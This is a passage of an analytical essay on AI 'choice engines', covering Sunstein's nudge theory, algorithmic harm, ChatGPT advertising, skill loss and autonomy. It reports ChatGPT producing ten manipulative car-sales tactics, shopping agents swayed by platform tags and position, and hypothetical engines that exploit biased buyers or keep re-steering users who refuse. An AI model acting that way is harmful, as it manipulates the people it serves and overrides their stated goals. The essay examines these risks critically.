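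Sunstein is more worried about systems that exploit people's biases. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling someone an expensive car. It mentioned ethical concerns and then supplied ten tactics, such as showing the buyer even more expensive cars first, claiming that stock is limited, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. He thought the guide was "not a bad start" toward a highly manipulative choice engine. Car dealers already use these tactics, but a system that learns which ones work on which customer would be new.

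The law professor Oren Bar-Gill and Sunstein develop this worry in *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), a book about sellers' algorithms. They argue that algorithms are likely to help consumers who are well informed and free of behavioral biases, and can seriously harm those who aren't. An algorithm predicts what a person will buy and at what price. This helps a seller offer people what they want when they know what that is, but the prediction also reflects any mistakes they make. In CHIBE's Q&A about the book, Sunstein gives the example of a hair restoration product that is unlikely to work, marketed to people who are optimistic enough to think it will.

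Personalization can make it easier for sellers to exploit a consumer's mistake. Suppose a hair product is worth $10 to each of 20 customers. Nineteen of them know this, but the twentieth, Bob, thinks it is worth $100. If the seller has to set a single price, $10 brings in $200 and $100 brings in only $100, so the seller charges $10 and the informed customers' presence protects Bob from overpaying. A seller who can identify Bob will charge him $100 and the others $10, so Bob loses $90 while the others pay the same as before.

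In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says that charging people more because they are richer or like a product more doesn't trouble him in the same way as charging them more because they are more biased. However, CEME's review of the book, *'Algorithmic Harm' by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, reports that personalized pricing makes markets of informed consumers more efficient but reduces the consumers' share of the gains. Informed consumers benefit more clearly when an algorithm personalizes which products they see.

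The reviewer, Akin Akinbusoye, also objects to dividing consumers into sophisticated and unsophisticated ones, since someone can understand one market well and another badly. Bar-Gill and Sunstein say the labels are shorthand for how likely a person is to make a mistake, not fixed types of people. On that reading, the objection suggests that the problem they describe is worse, because if almost everyone is likely to make mistakes in some market, a system that follows a person across markets will eventually find one where that person does.

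In a reply to critics, also titled *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) stand by the claim that personalization can both benefit and harm consumers. They discuss what would be lost by forbidding personalization and whether the remedies they prefer are feasible. They also ask whether algorithms could be said to have an unconscious.

A good choice engine has to work out who is making which mistake, and a seller needs the same information to overcharge Bob. The better engines get at identifying mistakes, the more harm they could do under a different owner. Consumers also can't count on their own engines to cancel out the sellers'. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, an earlier summary of the research, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) welcome price-comparison apps and "digital butlers" such as Alexa, but doubt that these can eliminate the harm, because sellers have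 structural advantages over buyers.

### Advertising in the engine

ChatGPT carried no advertising when Sunstein tried it as a choice engine in 2024. OpenAI began selling ads in it in February 2026, and by late August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, up from 20,000 in late August according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

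According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets what a ChatGPT user wants over several turns of a conversation, and the system then runs an auction and places sponsored messages. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, according to its announcement *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

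Nothing here shows that the advertisers who buy space near ChatGPT's answers influence what it recommends. But ChatGPT is the most popular candidate for a general choice engine, and the company that runs it now earns money when users respond to sellers. The advertising system also uses the same conversations that an engine needs to personalize its advice. A sponsored agent goes further, since it may look to the user much like a choice engine while acting for the seller of one of the options.

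Labels on paid placements offer limited protection when an AI agent does the shopping. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. But sponsors usually pay for a better position, and the advantage of the top row outweighed the penalty for the tag in all three models, though only narrowly for Gemini. An "Overall Pick" tag, the platform's own endorsement, raised the chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent. A platform could therefore steer shopping agents toward its most profitable products much more effectively with endorsements than with ads.

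### Which safeguards would catch which problem?

Sunstein wants governments to adapt existing consumer protection law to AI. He also suggests giving choice engines guardrails like those other scholars have proposed for retirement plans. These include limits on hidden fees and on dominated options, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. At a minimum, he wants every form of choice architecture scrutinized for deception and manipulation.

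A limit on dominated options works against both errors and bad motives, because a regulator doesn't have to ask why the engine recommended a worse product. The limit would apply to an agent that buys the more expensive of two identical staplers, but to very little else, because most products are better in some respects and worse in others. Sunstein would impose it only where it is clear which option is dominated. An engine that favors whatever is in the top row could comply almost all the time, and so could a coarse engine that puts every worker in the same decent fund.

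Limits on hidden fees mainly restrain sellers. They would also help an honestly designed engine, which can't account for fees it can't detect, but they wouldn't address position effects.

Scrutiny for deception and manipulation is aimed at dishonest designers. It would probably miss a biased engine, because nobody at the company intended the model to favor the second column. It might also miss some exploitation, because an engine trained to maximize sales could learn to find people like Bob without anyone having decided that it should. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen recognize that legal requirements about a wrongdoer's state of mind are an obstacle here, and they propose transparency requirements partly to get around it.

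They also propose coding a limit into the algorithm on how much worse uninformed or biased consumers can fare than informed and rational ones. This would catch the seller who overcharges Bob, whatever the seller intended. It would catch an honest but biased engine only if its errors hurt uninformed people more, so an engine that gave everyone equally bad advice would pass. The regulator would also need to know who is uninformed or biased, which is the same difficult problem the engine faces.

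A right not to be manipulated would be broader. In *Manipulation as Theft*, a 2022 article that he cites in *Brave New World?*, Sunstein supports a moral right of this kind but worries that a general legal right would be vague and cover too much. He thinks lawmakers should probably start by prohibiting particular practices. Either version would target manipulators, so it wouldn't cover a model that is merely easy to influence. A fiduciary duty might cover more than both, because fiduciaries generally owe care as well as loyalty, and a company that never checked its engine for obvious biases would have trouble showing it had been careful.

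An auditor could easily test an engine by sending it the same request many times, changing the order of the options, the default and the tags, as these experiments did, to see whether the advice changes. Halimeh and colleagues recommend that developers run standard tests like this, and Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing each model's sensitivities on a public dashboard. Neither proposal requires proof of bad intent. But an engine that always recommends its sponsor's product, wherever it appears on the page, would pass such a test. To catch it, the auditor would have to change who is paying, which requires access to the company's commercial arrangements as well as its model.

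## Does a right to opt out protect autonomy?

Even an honest, unbiased engine would steer people. Sunstein defends this steering on the grounds that people remain free to refuse it. His critics answer that someone can keep the right to refuse and still lose autonomy. They define autonomy as self-rule, which requires people to form and exercise their own judgment as well as to have options.

### What Sunstein takes from Mill and Hayek

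In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein presents John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek as defenders of free choice who emphasize what choosers know. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or not fit the case. Hayek said much the same about central planners, who lack people's local knowledge.

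If the main reason to leave people alone is that they know their own interests best, AI weakens it. In *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute reconstructs the argument that an engine can know more than its users about their biases and what they will want next year, and can correct their mistakes without taking any option away. This defense doesn't cover every engine Sunstein has in mind. In *Brave New World?*, he says engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of externalities, and consumers can't opt out of a requirement.

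McCord thinks Sunstein uses only Mill's epistemic argument and leaves out his claim that people develop perception, judgment and moral preference only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. By McCord's account, Sunstein does this even though he himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic".

### Does good advice weaken judgment?

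Someone who accepts a choice engine's advice about a car may get a better car, and doing this once does no harm. But McCord argues that someone who accepts such advice for every significant choice over a decade will lose the ability to judge it. They could still opt out, but they would lack the judgment that makes opting out useful.

This could happen to sensible people, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engine makes 100 recommendations and 90 are good. A user rejects half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, and each rejection turns a bad outcome into a good one or a good one into a bad one. She gets 86 good outcomes, fewer than the 90 she would get by accepting everything. If a new owner then makes the engine worse, so that only 50 recommendations are good, she gets 70 good outcomes, while a user who accepts everything gets 50. Rejecting recommendations improves her results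 only after the engine gets worse, and by then she may have stopped judging them for herself.

McCord cites three studies as early evidence, but two of them measure people while they are using AI, which doesn't show whether they have lost any skill. In the relevant one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students AI for mathematics practice. McCord reports that the students scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without AI. He doesn't mention that the researchers also tested a version that gave hints instead of answers. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), the hints largely removed the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this isn't evidence that students became able to do more on their own.

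Newer experiments have found similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers later took away. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, people who had used the assistant solved 76 percent, compared with 89 percent for the others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar drop for logic puzzles after people lost access to a simulated assistant. Later skill depended less on how often people had asked for help than on how much reasoning they had done themselves.

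Evidence from working life is more limited. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In an observational study of colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterward. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients differed between the two periods. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides evidence on the other side.

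An engine that shows one car labeled "Best For You" spares the user the reasoning, so these results give McCord some support. But they mostly concern skills with right answers, and his claim is about the ability to judge what matters in one's own life. Buying a car every ten years gives people little practice at that anyway, so the objection has more force for everyday choices, such as what to eat or read. Researchers could test it by giving people an engine for a year, including some bad recommendations, and checking whether these users reject fewer of the bad ones than people who hadn't used an engine.

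Sunstein's most relevant reply is *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), which he wrote a decade before his papers on AI choice engines. He points out that people often choose not to choose, leaving decisions to spouses, friends and professionals because they are busy, lack expertise or dislike the task. An institution that makes them choose anyway, in order to make them independent and self-sufficient, is overriding their wishes for their own good. Sunstein notes that this concern with character belongs to the romantic side of Mill's defense of liberty, and he treats it as a possible reason for paternalism.

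This is a good reply to anyone who would force people to choose, but it doesn't show that relying on an engine leaves people's judgment intact. Sunstein also can't dismiss a policy just because it is paternalistic. He grants that requiring people to choose may be right where they need to learn or to develop their own preferences, at least if it doesn't lead to more or bigger mistakes. He also suggests that people may not be able to hand over some choices, such as whom to marry.

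Sunstein also concedes that the decision not to choose may itself reflect present bias, because the effort of learning comes now and the benefits come later. This could help him answer much of McCord's objection. If relying on an engine weakens someone's judgment, the loss is an internality, so an engine designed to reduce internalities should take it into account and might sometimes ask users to compare the options themselves. McCord could still say that self-rule matters even when losing it does a person no other harm. Better experiments won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

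### When the engine's model becomes the standard

Rizzo and Whitman doubt that anyone can know what an informed, unbiased version of a person would choose. McCord worries that the engine's guess will gradually become true. A user starts with her own preferences, but following recommendations partly reshapes them, and eventually she wants whatever the engine recommends. McCord calls this "constitutional drift" and thinks it will feel like self-improvement to the user.

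In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016), Sunstein accepts that default rules can help shape preferences and values. His general answer to worries about agency is that people always choose within some choice architecture, much of which they didn't select. That is true, so influence on preferences can't by itself amount to a loss of autonomy. But a choice engine would also use the preferences it had shaped as evidence that its advice was good, which contract law and custom don't do.

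Sunstein compares good nudges to a GPS because they make life easier to navigate. This answers the claim that all nudges threaten agency, but it doesn't answer McCord's argument about drift, because drift changes where people want to go.

Growing agreement between a user and an engine could occur without drift, because the engine might be learning the user's tastes or the user might be learning facts about the products. To test for drift, researchers could randomly assign similar people to two engines that supply the same facts but start with different priorities, one favoring comfortable cars and the other favoring low running costs. After a year, everyone would choose without an engine. A difference between the two groups' choices would show that the recommendations had changed their preferences. If the groups wanted the same cars and the engines had adjusted to them, the engines had learned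 the users' tastes. McCord cites no evidence of this kind, so drift remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Is choice architecture inevitable?

An employer can't avoid picking some default, and Sunstein claims more broadly that nobody can avoid choice architecture. He notes that even the numbering of television channels matters, since people are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at the Oxford institute that invited Sunstein to lecture on liberal AI, disputes the broader claim in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025).

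Koralus argues that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects of any size, and that some of the effects shrink as people gain experience. Many choices can probably be presented in lots of equivalent ways with about the same results. He also objects to Sunstein applying the word "architecture" to things that nobody designed, including a sunny day and a romantic moon. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their streets urban planning wouldn't show that planning is inevitable. Sunstein replies to such critics that even customs nudge the people who live with them.

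A choice engine can't avoid having some choice architecture, but its designer could let users sort the list by price or weight without predicting what they will regret or recommending one option. Deliberate, personalized steering therefore still has to be justified on welfare grounds.

Koralus is more concerned about what large-scale steering would do to learning. Markets and science adapt because many people try different things and respond to what happens. For much of the twentieth century, many employees had pensions that required almost no decisions, so it was reasonable to ignore the subject, but that habit hurt them when the system changed. Automatic enrollment in an index fund may solve the current problem, but people who have never had to think about it could be unprepared for the next change. McCord similarly argues that the local knowledge Hayek described doesn't exist until people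 make choices and live with the consequences, so an engine can't collect it in advance.

Sunstein could answer that engines personalize their advice, so people would still end up with different things. Koralus anticipates this and says that even personalized advice relies on the engine's model of how the world works. If the model rules out an unfamiliar product, few people will try it and discover that the model was wrong. This concern is serious if one engine dominates, but smaller if people use many engines that disagree. Koralus does not estimate the size of the effect.

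He also doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings about soda, and concludes that many personalized nudges make sense only under central control. That conclusion seems hasty, because Edna, the professor who kept putting off joining her retirement plan, might happily pay for an assistant that enrolled her.

### Would an assistant that asks questions avoid steering?

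Koralus wants AI to behave more like a good philosophy tutor than a salesperson. A tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions and can defend their own answers, without trying to convert them. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. For example, Koralus might order fish and vegetables in a hurry, and would order the same after careful thought. But if the delivery app displays a big sign about today's most popular dishes, fear of missing out may lead him to order something he wouldn't choose on reflection.

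An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. One assistant might ask a car buyer what fuel will cost over five years, and another might ask how it would feel to drive the car to a friend's wedding. Neither recommends a car, but buyers would probably choose differently depending on which one they used. Koralus concedes that asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy, and that a tutor's own views affect which questions come up. He responds that the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth, and that users must control the system and choose which communities' questions it draws on.

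Koralus's standard is closer to Sunstein's than it looks, since both judge a choice by whether it would survive better thinking. McCord's question about who defines the ideal chooser also applies to Koralus, because someone has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus admits that nobody can settle this completely. But his assistant lets users do the weighing themselves and see what they are being asked to consider. That makes it a better answer to the worry about lost judgment, and the mathematics tutor that gave hints is modest evidence in its favor.

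It also takes more of the user's time. Someone who wants an answer about phone settings and gets a long discussion has good reason to complain, and Sunstein's defense of choosing not to choose applies in full. Koralus knows that endless questions cause paralysis, and wants the assistant to keep the burden low. One possible compromise is what Sunstein's earlier work calls simplified active choosing, which means asking people whether they want to choose for themselves or take a default. He points out that even this imposes a choice on people who didn't want one.

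### Steering that adapts when people refuse

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for steering that uses large amounts of data and keeps adjusting to the person. Stuart Mills and Henrik Skaug Sætra build on her work in *The autonomous choice architect* (2022), which describes a system that collects feedback and changes its approach so quickly that a person may never escape being nudged, even though they can reject any one nudge.

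Suppose that each attempt to steer a user has a 20 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent. The user will probably resist any one attempt, but after ten different attempts, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one has worked. The real figure could be lower if people get annoyed, or higher if the system learns from each refusal.

Sunstein has said that nudges needn't be invisible, citing fuel economy labels and cigarette warnings as examples. Everyone sees the same cigarette warning, but Koralus points out that if one person gets a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about in public. Disclosure may not help much either. Sunstein cites a study of end-of-life care in which people made essentially the same choices even when they were told about a default and that someone had picked it because it affects decisions. He takes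 this as a sign that defaults don't bother people, but it could equally mean that knowing about a nudge doesn't help people resist it.

Automated steering also makes it harder to see who is responsible. Mills and Sætra imagine a restaurant company whose AI gives each customer a different menu to maximize profits, and nobody there can explain why a customer got a particular menu. They conclude that people at the company are still responsible, because those people chose the goal, the data and the parts of the menu that the system could change. The danger is that the company's people will deny responsibility, or say that customers were free to ignore the menu.

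Sunstein's own principles address this problem, but his replies about navigation and choosing not to choose don't, because a person who declines advice hasn't delegated anything. He accepts that autonomy is at risk when designers don't respect people's ends or when opting out is seriously limited. For an engine that adapts, a meaningful opt-out has to cover the steering as well as each recommendation. Users would need a way to turn off personalization and stop further attempts to steer them.

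### The cheapest car

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant for the cheapest car she can buy today. It finds one for $18,000 and a similar one for $18,800 that would save her $250 a year in fuel. Based on buyers like her, it predicts an 80 percent chance that she will regret buying the cheaper car.

In an easier case of Sunstein's, Jones likes two cars equally and expects to keep his for at least five years. He plainly makes a mistake when he ignores fuel costs and buys the slightly cheaper car, because the other would have saved him money after six months. Nadia's case is less clear, because she would need more than three years to recover the extra $800, and the assistant doesn't know why she wants to spend so little. If she had to put the $800 on a credit card at 25 percent, she would pay about $200 in interest in the first year, which is most of the fuel saving. She might also plan to sell the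 car in two years. The 80 percent figure means little unless the assistant also predicts how likely she is to regret buying the other car.

The assistant should list the $18,000 car first, because that is what she asked for. It can add a sentence about the fuel savings, which informs her without changing her goal. It could instead ask how long she plans to keep the car, as Koralus might prefer. That question steers her a little, since it draws her attention to fuel costs rather than safety, but she still decides how much they matter.

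Putting the $18,800 car first with the label "Best For You" would be harder to defend. Nadia would still have her right to opt out, since she could scroll down and buy the other car. But the assistant would have replaced her goal of spending as little as possible today with its own estimate of a better one. Sunstein's GPS comparison doesn't cover this, because a GPS device doesn't change the destination when it predicts that the driver won't like the restaurant she chose.

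If Nadia had said "just pick a car for me", the same recommendation would be fine, because she would have chosen to let the assistant decide. It could select the $18,800 car and explain why without overriding anything she had said.

If a car buyer reads about the fuel savings from a more efficient car and still wants the cheaper one, the assistant should help her buy it. The assistant might instead show her a message from an imagined future self and, if she ignores that, a story about a buyer who regretted the same choice. Each refusal would then give the assistant information for its next attempt, so her right to say no would protect her much less than it seems to.
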